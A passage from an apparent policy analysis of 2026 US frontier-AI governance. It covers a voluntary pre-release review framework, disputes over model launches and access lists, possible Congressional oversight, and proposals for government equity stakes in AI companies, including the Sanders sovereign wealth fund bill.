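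The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have it to themselves. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block launches (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked during a review would have to sue under some other law.

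The administration gave up very little by including a clause against mandatory licensing in the order, because it could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without a statute, as an article in Just Security explains. The clause covers only the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Commerce therefore did not breach the order when it used export law against Anthropic ten days later, though critics have called that action inconsistent with the order.

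The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies several possible gaps in the voluntary approach. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define coverage too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find a danger. Collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would also give hackers an attractive target.

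### GPT-5.6 and the July report

OpenAI was the first company to hold back a launch after the order. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch but had limited it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, includes both statements.

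Conner takes the green light as formal approval, which reads too much into a phrase from a news story. Altman's own words are better evidence. He wrote that OpenAI was "working with the government to get to general availability as fast as we can", which suggests he did not think the company could simply pick a date.

CNBC went further on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter who said officials were dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews.com republished the report as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic had made that choice through Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar cyber programme called Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. According to Reporter.gr's Greek account of the report, *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής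 νοημοσύνης*, the official added that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided the timing and extent of their launches.

Other outlets made the report sound more settled than it was. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, wrote that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists "now require government approval". Reporter.gr says only that this might happen under Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the administration had launched that week. The June order tasks the clearinghouse with coordinating the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. A different part of the order has developers and officials choose partners together, so if Gold Eagle does approve customers, it has taken on a job the order did not give it.

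The official's denial and CNBC's sources could both be right. If officials ask for a limited launch and the company agrees, the company has technically made the decision. That describes the GPT-5.6 launch fairly well. Whether OpenAI decided freely depends on what it expected to happen if it refused, and it had just seen Anthropic's models go offline.

### What is known about the framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around its 1 August deadline and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. It does not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026), published by Lawfare on 13 October, lists unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. Conner calls the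 arrangement a de facto licensing system, meaning that companies in practice need permission that no law requires. Most of what outsiders know comes from the June order and from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the meetings.

| Subject | What is known | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks; open models excluded | What counts as state of the art, or as a risk |
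| Tests | A classified benchmark of cyber abilities | The tasks and the threshold |
| Timing | Up to 30 days of government access; officials want a nearly finished version | How long partners then have the model alone; what happens if reviewers still have doubts on day 30 |
| Security | High-security storage, limits on which employees may use the model, and logs of who does | The exact terms |
| First customers | Developers and officials choose them together | The list, how to join it, and whether foreign governments qualify |
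| Reviewers | Officials from several agencies | Who has the final word |

Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can take back published weights, so testing before release is more important for an open model than for a closed one. The exclusion may have practical reasons, since Chinese open-weight developers would not submit their models anyway, and a court might treat a restriction on publishing weights as a restriction on speech. But an American company could avoid the review by publishing its weights. That matters little while open models trail the best closed ones, but it would matter a lot if they caught up.

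The companies that know what the framework says include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) found smaller laboratories unhappy about being left out. A start-up with a strong model can't tell whether the framework covers it without asking the government, and asking tells the government about a product that the start-up's larger competitors don't know exists.

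Organizations that want early access also face unclear rules. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that trusted-partner status may be among the most sought-after in corporate America, even though its rules are a mystery. A regional bank might benefit more from the model than a large software company, because it has fewer staff to find flaws by hand. The order lists community banks and rural hospitals among the places that should get better cyber tools, but does not explain how they would apply.

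### Whether a company can refuse

On paper, a company can refuse at any point. OpenAI and Anthropic had let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to the same testing by the time Trump signed the order. In June Meta was the last holdout among the big American developers, and the administration was pressing it to agree, according to New York Times reporting cited in *The Once And Future Fable #4*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Meta replied that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. By August it was among the companies with access to the framework.

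On 29 September Trump and the six company heads signed their voluntary accord, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The reported terms deal with how companies supervise themselves and leave the choice of first customers to the August framework. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported.

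Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Defense Department, is a member of the Force. In October he said he would use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. The Commerce Department runs export controls, so Michael would need Howard Lutnick's help to carry out the threat. But Lutnick had already done it once, so a company planning a launch can't assume he would refuse.

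A company that received such a letter for declining a voluntary review would have an unusually good case against it. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, export law already fits ordinary use of a model poorly, and Michael's remark would help the company argue that the government was punishing a refusal rather than controlling an export. The Supreme Court has also limited threats of this kind where speech is involved. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), it ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent distributors notices about books it disliked and hinted at prosecution. To rely on that ruling, the company would have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech, which no Supreme Court decision settles. It might also lose weeks of sales before a judge ruled.

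The two cases from the summer show why a board might choose to cooperate. OpenAI accepted a limited launch and received approval 12 days later. Anthropic did not withdraw its models when officials asked, and lost them for 18 days. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, predicted that taking part might be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework works for companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

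### What a company planning a release must do

For a large American developer with a closed model at or near the frontier, the position in early December 2026 is roughly as follows.

1. Follow state law. This is law. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it.
2. Obey any export letter. This is law. If Commerce has sent the company an is-informed letter naming the model, the company needs a licence before foreigners get it. Without a letter, federal law has no general requirement to seek permission for a release.
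3. Set up the controls, outside audit and board committee in the September Accord. This is a promise, and only the six signatories have made it.
4. Let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the model. This is a promise by the companies that have signed agreements with the center.
5. Ask officials whether the framework covers the model. This is a promise for companies that accepted the framework in August, and informal pressure for anyone else. The company can't answer the question itself, because the threshold is classified.
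6. Give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before any partner gets it, and keep the model in secure storage with access logs. This is also a promise for companies inside the framework and informal pressure for those outside it.
7. Agree on the first customers with officials. This is mostly informal pressure. The June order presents it as something a developer may choose to do, and companies inside the framework may have promised more in terms that nobody has published.
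8. Delay the general release until officials stop objecting. This is informal pressure. No published document requires it, but OpenAI did it with GPT-5.6.
9. Report serious jailbreaks after the release. This is a promise by Anthropic, which made it in order to end the June dispute. California law separately requires reports of critical safety incidents.

If a company has a covered model ready on 1 March, the government uses its full 30 days, and the partner stage lasts as long as OpenAI's did, the public gets the model around 12 April. Six weeks is a long wait if competitors are only a few months behind. But it sets the company back by less than that, because the company would have spent some of those weeks testing anyway and can keep using the model to develop the next one.

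### Secret rules or a published statute

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test itself. If the NSA published its tasks, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that laboratories might "game" the benchmarks. Foreign intelligence services would also learn which attacks the United States worries about most. There is even a case for hiding the partner list, since hackers could use it to choose which organizations to break into for an unreleased model.

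The government can also point to its speed. Anthropic revealed Mythos in April, Trump signed the order in June, and the framework was ready in August. Congress passed no law on frontier models in that time. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, argued that, without a new law, companies could simply show new models to the Commerce Department's center a few weeks before release. It also warned that a regulatory "choke point" eventually becomes a political tool for whoever holds office next.

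That warning applies at least as much to the present arrangement. Since June the administration has had a choke point, and no statute limits how the next president can use it. A statute could set a deadline for decisions, require officials to give reasons and let a judge review the decisions.

A statute could be published without revealing the test. An examination board keeps its questions secret but publishes the syllabus, the date and the appeal procedure. The government could likewise classify the tasks while publishing the kinds of ability it looks for, who decides, how long the review takes, and how a hospital or a bank can become a partner. This information would help small developers and be of little use to foreign spies. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, support the broader idea that rules for developing and releasing models can be public,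 arguing that outsiders could verify and independently audit whether companies comply.

In September a coalition of critics from the left and right asked the White House to publish the secret framework, according to Stan (2026). In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan argues that hidden rules favor the large companies that have read them. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

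The most serious objection is that nobody could detect favoritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned in June that the administration could use the government's role in choosing partners against companies it is in conflict with. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the Democratic one. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under the present rules the Democrats might never find out, and they would have no obvious way to appeal if they did.

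Conner thinks the government should keep some power over releases. He accepts that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. That would answer most of the argument for speed, because officials could still act within hours, as Commerce did in June. They would then have to justify the restriction to someone outside the administration.

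Statutes have drawbacks too. A list of dangerous abilities can go out of date, and Congress amends laws slowly. Required testing also costs money, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. On the day of the June order, OpenAI asked for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by the Commerce center, along with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that the request might reflect business interests as well as real concern, because such rules favor well-funded companies and might shut out cheap Chinese models. Congress could reduce the burden on small companies by setting a high threshold for testing, and it would have to choose that threshold in public, where start-ups could object.

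On balance, the arguments for speed and secrecy justify a classified test and a short emergency power, but not keeping the rules secret from the companies and customers they affect.

### What the November election may change

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. From January, Democrats will chair the committees and control most subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote on election night that Democrats would "need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". He was replying to a user who had suggested televised trials of technology executives, so the remark was more a joke about oversight in general than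 a plan for the release framework.

Congress could easily subpoena the framework. Several senators had already written to the administration over the summer asking for details. A committee could demand the text from the agencies and hear about the classified test in a closed session. It could also question the companies that attended the August meetings, since a promise of confidentiality does not normally excuse a witness from answering Congress. The administration might refuse and fight in court for months, but the companies would have less reason to resist.

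So far the Democrats' promises have focused on Nvidia and chip exports. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as leader on 1 December, has promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia's leadership. Democrats have also signaled they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. They have not agreed on who would run these investigations. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen, Schumer's rival for the leadership, had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but Schumer hasn't taken a position on it.

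Several bills already exist. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The new version would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal law, require more reporting of safety incidents, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. Obernolte has not yet signed on to the changes. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, which defines the models it covers by their abilities, according to *The Once And Future Fable #5*, another issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter. Conner treats the AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt at some of the safeguards he wants.

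As reported, neither Trahan's changes nor Moran's bill would settle who gets a new model first. The government receives incident reports after harm happens, while the dispute over Mythos was about which 120 organizations could use a model before any harm had occurred. A bill on that question would need a rule for choosing partners. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has come closer by proposing that the government have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk, but that would not determine which customers get access first.

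Democrats can't pass such a bill alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. The most promising sign of wider support is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members from both parties launched in November with Moran as a co-chair and more than two dozen members. A more realistic route may be a short amendment to a bill Trump wants to sign, such as the annual defense or spending bill. The amendment could require the administration to publish everything in the framework except the classified test, without deciding whether the government should have a veto over releases.

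## Government shares in AI companies and claims on their revenue

The government earns no money from its influence over model releases. In 2026 Trump, Altman and Sanders each suggested that the American public should own part of the AI companies, though they meant very different things. As of early December, nobody has announced a government stake in a frontier developer. But the government has taken shares in dozens of other companies since 2025, and those deals show what a stake in an AI developer might give it.

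### What each kind of stake controls

An ordinary share gives its owner part of any dividends, part of the price if somebody buys the company, and usually a vote. A 5 percent stake seldom decides a vote. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26 percent, so a government with 5 percent could not have outvoted them when they agreed. A passive shareholder promises not to use its influence at all.

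A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If the fixed price is $20 and the shares rise to $50, the warrant is worth about $30 a share. If they fall to $10, the holder doesn't use it. The holder has no vote until it buys the shares.

| Form | Income | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive shares | Dividends and any rise in value | Little or none | Intel |
| Warrants | The gain above the fixed price | None until the holder buys | MP Materials, Lithium Americas |
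| Golden share | Usually none | Veto over listed decisions | U.S. Steel |
| Share of sales | Part of the revenue, even if the company makes a loss | None over the company | Nvidia's chips for China |

The government doesn't always pay cash for these rights. According to CBS News, the Energy Department got warrants for 5 percent of Lithium Americas, a mining company, in exchange for letting the company repay a loan later. The Defense Department, by contrast, agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which makes rare earth magnets, and also received a ten-year warrant.

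Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals worth around $30 billion since the start of Trump's second term, many of them using structures whose legal authority has not been tested in court. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that Washington has many dealmakers but "no chief investment officer", so an AI stake would join a portfolio that nobody manages as a whole.

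### Intel

In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that the government would take about 10 percent of the company. He said he had suggested the stake to Tan and that Tan had agreed.

The government received 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, a total of $8.9 billion. It paid with $5.7 billion in grants it already owed Intel under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and $3.2 billion it owed Intel from a programme for secure military chips. It took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also got a warrant for another 5 percent at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up its majority of the chip manufacturing business. The warrant works a little like a golden share, because it makes giving up that majority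 expensive for Intel, though it doesn't forbid it.

So far the investment has done very well. Mint reports that the shares were worth as much as $61 billion before a selloff cut that to about $41 billion. Trump told TIME in September that the stake had made the country about "$60 billion", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, but that is close to the peak value of the whole holding. Subtracting the cost leaves a paper gain of about $52 billion at the peak and $32 billion after the selloff.

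Intel is a poor guide to how OpenAI shares might perform. The government bought into a struggling chipmaker at a low price, whereas a purchase of OpenAI shares in late 2026 would be at a record valuation. The government also had unpaid grants to trade for Intel shares, and it owes OpenAI nothing comparable. Some of Intel's rise may reflect investors' belief that the government will steer customers to a company it partly owns, in which case part of the gain would have come at the expense of Intel's competitors.

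### U.S. Steel

The government got its golden share in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. A foreign buyer needs to clear a national security review, and the president can block the purchase, so Trump could set conditions for approving it.

The share requires U.S. Steel to get the president's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, change its name, send production or jobs abroad, or cut the investments Nippon promised. For set periods, it also needs consent to close or idle plants, a power the administration used to keep the Illinois plant open. The president appoints one of the independent directors. The company's charter gives these powers to Trump by name while he is president, and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The share pays no dividend.

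A golden share in an AI laboratory could give the government a veto over different decisions, such as releasing a model above some level of ability, sending weights abroad or selling the company to a foreign buyer. It would give the government far more say than a 5 percent shareholding, but the public would earn nothing from it. Nippon accepted the terms because it needed permission to buy U.S. Steel, and an American laboratory that isn't selling itself doesn't need permission. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) mentions a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates in OpenAI's latest round, but a small foreign holding gives the reviewers much less leverage than a takeover. Without a foreign buyer, the government would need the company's agreement or a new law to get a golden share.

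### Nvidia's payments on sales to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. The arrangement raised little money, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chip. It also looked unlawful, because the Constitution bars Congress from taxing exports and the 2018 export control law bars the Commerce Department from charging a fee for considering a licence application.

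In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 percent. The terms of January 2026 solve the legal problem of taxing exports by taxing the chips as imports. The chips must be independently tested in the United States before they go to China, and a presidential proclamation issued the same week puts a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they arrive from Taiwan, where Nvidia has them made. The tariff is based on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs concerned a different law and does not affect this one.

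The published rate is 25 percent. Customs officers normally charge this kind of duty on the value declared at import, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays, so the government's share of the final sale could be less than 25 percent.

A challenger could argue that the chips enter the country only because the licence terms require it, so the tariff is in effect an export tax. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exported cargo because it was a tax on exports. But Nvidia wants the licences and has little reason to bring the case. A tariff also wouldn't work for AI models, since a model's answer sent from a data center in Virginia to a customer in Singapore never passes through customs.

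### What Altman and Trump have proposed

Altman's talks with the administration about a public stake reportedly go back to early 2025 (The Next Web, *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*). In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in AP, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026). That wording doesn't commit OpenAI to handing over its own shares, because a fund could provide such a stake by buying shares in hundreds of companies that use AI.

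Trump went further on 5 June, when he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible targets for a government stake, which he said "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Later that month he said it would make Americans rich (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Semafor reported that his advisers were still weighing how such a stake might work, and its reporter saw many reasons why one would probably never materialize. She also thought the June export controls on Anthropic could become a step towards public shareholding if Trump chose to press the companies. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, was skeptical too.

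OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake on the assumption that its main American competitors would give up as much. If OpenAI alone issued free shares to the government, its investors would lose about 5 percent of their holding while Anthropic's lost nothing. If every laboratory did the same, their relative positions wouldn't change, and the companies might hope to avoid a much larger claim. Nobody has published terms that settle whether the shares would carry votes or what the companies would get in return.

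In the TIME interview of 28 September, published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalizing the laboratories. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." On 23 November he told CNBC that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems, such as whether the government could be accused of insider trading. That worry applies equally to OpenAI, because the Commerce Department learns about unreleased models before investors do.

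None of this has produced an announced agreement. OpenAI's newest money comes from private investors such as Coatue, T. Rowe Price and SoftBank, along with the Emirati group. Nairametrics, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI had received about $11 billion by 6 November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking $1.4 trillion. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written confirmation from the company, whereas OpenAI announced the $852 billion valuation in March.

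### Anthropic's separate fund

Anthropic has avoided a government shareholding but has not rejected publicly owned investment funds. In July a person familiar with the matter said the company and the administration had not discussed a stake, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. Anthropic declined to comment. Sanders's bill, however, quotes Anthropic as having proposed a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) to "shape the sector's behavior" and spread the wealth from AI more fairly.

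Anthropic announced a fund of its own on 18 October, a month before its shares began trading. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it might give money to nonprofits or directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic says none of the shares will pay for lobbying or political giving.

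The growth clause could mean that each 50 percent step is measured from the previous step or from the original baseline. If Anthropic became ten times as valuable as the baseline, it would pass five steps under the first reading, and the fund could hold 15 percent. Under the second, it would pass 18 steps, and the fund could hold 41 percent. Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline when it announced the plan, and the board can decline to add anything.

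Anthropic's 5 percent stake for a public benefit fund, its founders' pledges to give away 80 percent of their equity, and a donation matching scheme for employees mean that about 20 percent of the company's shares are meant for public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. That is four times what OpenAI reportedly discussed. But the public has no legal right to any of it and no say in how Anthropic spends it. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it hard to judge "because it's all so abstract", according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public, so that neither Anthropic nor the government would decide how to use them.

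### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The measure is labeled a tax, but an AI company would pay it in newly issued stock, enough for the Treasury to hold half of the company's shares in every class. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, so an investor who owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent. The tax would apply again whenever the company issued more shares, so each new share given to an employee would require another for the fund.

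The tax covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, from AI data centers, from the chips and equipment inside them, or from advanced robots. Chip designers and cloud providers, as well as the laboratories, would owe it. As written, the definition also includes foreign companies such as TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips, though it is hard to see how the Treasury would make TSMC issue the shares.

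Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work, and the tax would apply to the AI part. Google would have to split its models and data centers from its search advertising, and SpaceX would have to separate from xAI. The bill also bars any entity in another business from holding an AI company. Read literally, this would stop Amazon from keeping the shares it bought in OpenAI this year, though Sanders may not have intended that.

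The government would use this stake to influence how the companies are run, unlike its passive stake in Intel. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and fill as many board seats as the shares allow. Its members would serve five-year terms, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker, and the Senate would confirm them. Their representatives on company boards would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Nobody could sue these representatives for putting those goals ahead of profit.

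Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people, which is close to the $1,000 he promises.

The source of the cash is less clear. Under the bill, payments cannot require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. A company pays dividends to all its shareholders alike, so for the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, half of it to private owners. OpenAI was still seeking money from investors in November. A company in that position could not pay dividends on that scale for some years, and it would have less to spend on research if it tried.

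*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Sanders's office, argues that if the companies lose value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. This is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But the payments depend on the fund's value. After a fall like Intel's, from $61 billion to $41 billion, a $1,030 payment would drop proportionally to about $690, reducing the income of families who had come to count on it.

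The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders will have to reintroduce it. If it then passed, Trump would probably veto it.

### What a stake would be worth to each person

The figures in the next table are calculations that assume a population of 340 million and a fund that pays out 4 percent of its value each year.

| OpenAI's valuation | Public share | Value of the shares | Per person, once | Per person, each year |
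|---|---|---|---|---|
| $852 billion (March 2026) | 5% | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| $1.25 trillion (reported, November) | 5% | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7 |
| $1.4 trillion (sought in September) | 5% | $70 billion | $206 | $8 |
| $852 billion | 50% | $426 billion | $1,253 | $50 |
| $1.25 trillion | 50% | $625 billion | $1,838 | $74 |
| $1.4 trillion | 50% | $700 billion | $2,059 | $82 |

The one-time and yearly figures are alternatives, because a fund that hands out all its shares has nothing left to fund yearly payments. The one-time figures are also too high in practice, because a government selling $625 billion of one company's stock would push the price down long before it finished.

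A fund holding 5 percent of both OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $111 billion and pay each person $13 a year, using the $965 billion valuation AP gave for Anthropic in June. For a 5 percent stake to pay each person $1,000 a year, the companies in the fund would need a combined value of $170 trillion, far more than the entire US stock market. If Google's parent company also contributed a 5 percent stake, the fund would be worth much more, though people would then also be sharing in profits from search advertising.

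Even Sanders's fund would depend mostly on companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Half of each, at their June valuations, comes to about $909 billion, or 13 percent of the fund's $7 trillion. The rest would have to come from chip designers, data center owners and AI businesses split off from the big technology companies.

Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders's bill cites as a model, is far larger per person than a fund built from OpenAI's 5 percent would be. It holds roughly $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or more than $100,000 each, and paid each resident $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The state built it over 50 years by putting oil revenue into a wide range of investments. OpenAI's 5 percent would come to less than $200 per American.

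A public stake might still be a good idea despite these sums, because shares in AI companies could grow enormously, and people would most need the money then. If OpenAI became 20 times as valuable as in November, the 5 percent stake would pay about $147 a year. But at anything near present values, a 5 percent fund would share little of the wealth, so the argument for it has to rest on future growth.

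### Shareholder, customer and regulator at once

The main objection to government shareholding is the conflict of interest that Huddleston and DeHaven describe. Speaking to CBS News, DeHaven compared a government that owns shares to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. The conflict is more serious in AI than in most industries because officials decide which systems agencies buy, which ones foreigners may use and, in practice, when some are released. Each of those decisions changes what AI companies are worth, and outsiders couldn't tell when one had favored a company the government partly owns.

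Owning shares in an AI company would add less to the government's financial interest than it seems, because the government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. If a company earns $100 in taxable profit, the Treasury collects $21, and a 5 percent shareholder could then receive at most about $4. Regulators have disciplined companies for decades even though the Treasury taxes those companies' profits. But the tax rate is the same for every company, so the Treasury gains about as much when Anthropic wins a customer as when OpenAI does. If the government held shares only in OpenAI, it would much prefer OpenAI to win.

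In February 2026, the Defense Department excluded Anthropic and announced its agreement with OpenAI at almost the same time. If the government had owned 5 percent of OpenAI, Anthropic's lawyers could have argued that officials had a financial motive as well as a political one, and a judge would have had to take the argument seriously. Officials also care about more than the Treasury's returns. Trump cites Intel's share price as a personal achievement, which gives him a reason to protect it.

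Altman's idea of equal stakes in every leading company would remove the government's reason to favor one over another. It would not help a start-up or an open-weight developer outside the fund, because their success would lower the value of the government's shares. The government would also gain little from competition among the large companies if it owned shares in all of them. People might receive $13 a year from the fund and pay more than that in higher prices.

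Nvidia's payments already create this conflict. The government should refuse the licence if the H200 is dangerous in Chinese hands and grant it without charge if it isn't. The 25 percent payment has no bearing on whether the chip is dangerous, but it gives the government a reason to approve the sales. It also applies only to sales that officials approve, so it affects licensing more directly than a tax on all profits would.

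### Whether a walled-off fund solves the problem

Supporters of public stakes reply that a separate fund could hold the shares without voting rights, as Kalash proposed. Officials could not then use the shares to make a company keep a plant open or change what its chatbot tells people about the president. This answers much of Thierer's worry about political pressure. If the law also separated the fund's managers from the agencies that test models, the managers would have no inside information to trade on.

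Non-voting shares protect the company from the government as a shareholder, but they do less to protect the public from a regulator with something to gain, because the Commerce Department would know about the fund either way. Once people received a yearly payment, they would have a reason to resist any rule that might reduce it. Hardly anyone would bother over $7, but with Sanders's $1,000, that resistance could become a serious obstacle to strict safety rules.

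The better remedy is to diversify. Norway's oil fund invests only outside Norway, so the government doesn't regulate the companies the fund invests in. An American fund could accept AI shares as a gift and gradually exchange them for shares in thousands of companies around the world. It would lose very little if the government restricted one laboratory. The public would give up some of its special claim on AI, but the arrangement would still fit OpenAI's April wording about a stake in growth.

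Sanders chose the opposite design because he wants the public to influence the companies, and a fund without votes can't do that. To try to control the conflicts, his bill would require commissioners to put their investments in a blind trust, bar them from working for an AI company for five years after leaving, and make the commission publish its votes every quarter. These rules would make it harder for commissioners to enrich themselves, but a commission told to promote both safety and the fund's solvency would still have to choose between them.

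Two of the bill's other protections look fragile. The president could remove a commissioner only for neglect or misconduct, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials in this way. The bill also bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies. But if the commission thought all companies were releasing new models too fast, it would want OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down together, which is the kind of coordination the bill forbids.

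However the government structured the public's shares in AI companies, it would not address the president's personal holdings. Trump holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, according to CBS News. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently. DeHaven thinks even the appearance of a conflict of interest is a problem.

A walled-off fund would need an act of Congress. Even if OpenAI gave the government a 5 percent stake, the president could not constitutionally send the proceeds to citizens until Congress had appropriated the money. Congress authorized the bank rescues of 2008, but the Trump administration has made its other deals without such a law. Some Democrats have already asked for documents about the stakes in the mining companies MP Materials, Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals, and DeHaven expects the new Congress to examine the government's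 shareholdings in 2027.

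## The US programme to sell American AI abroad

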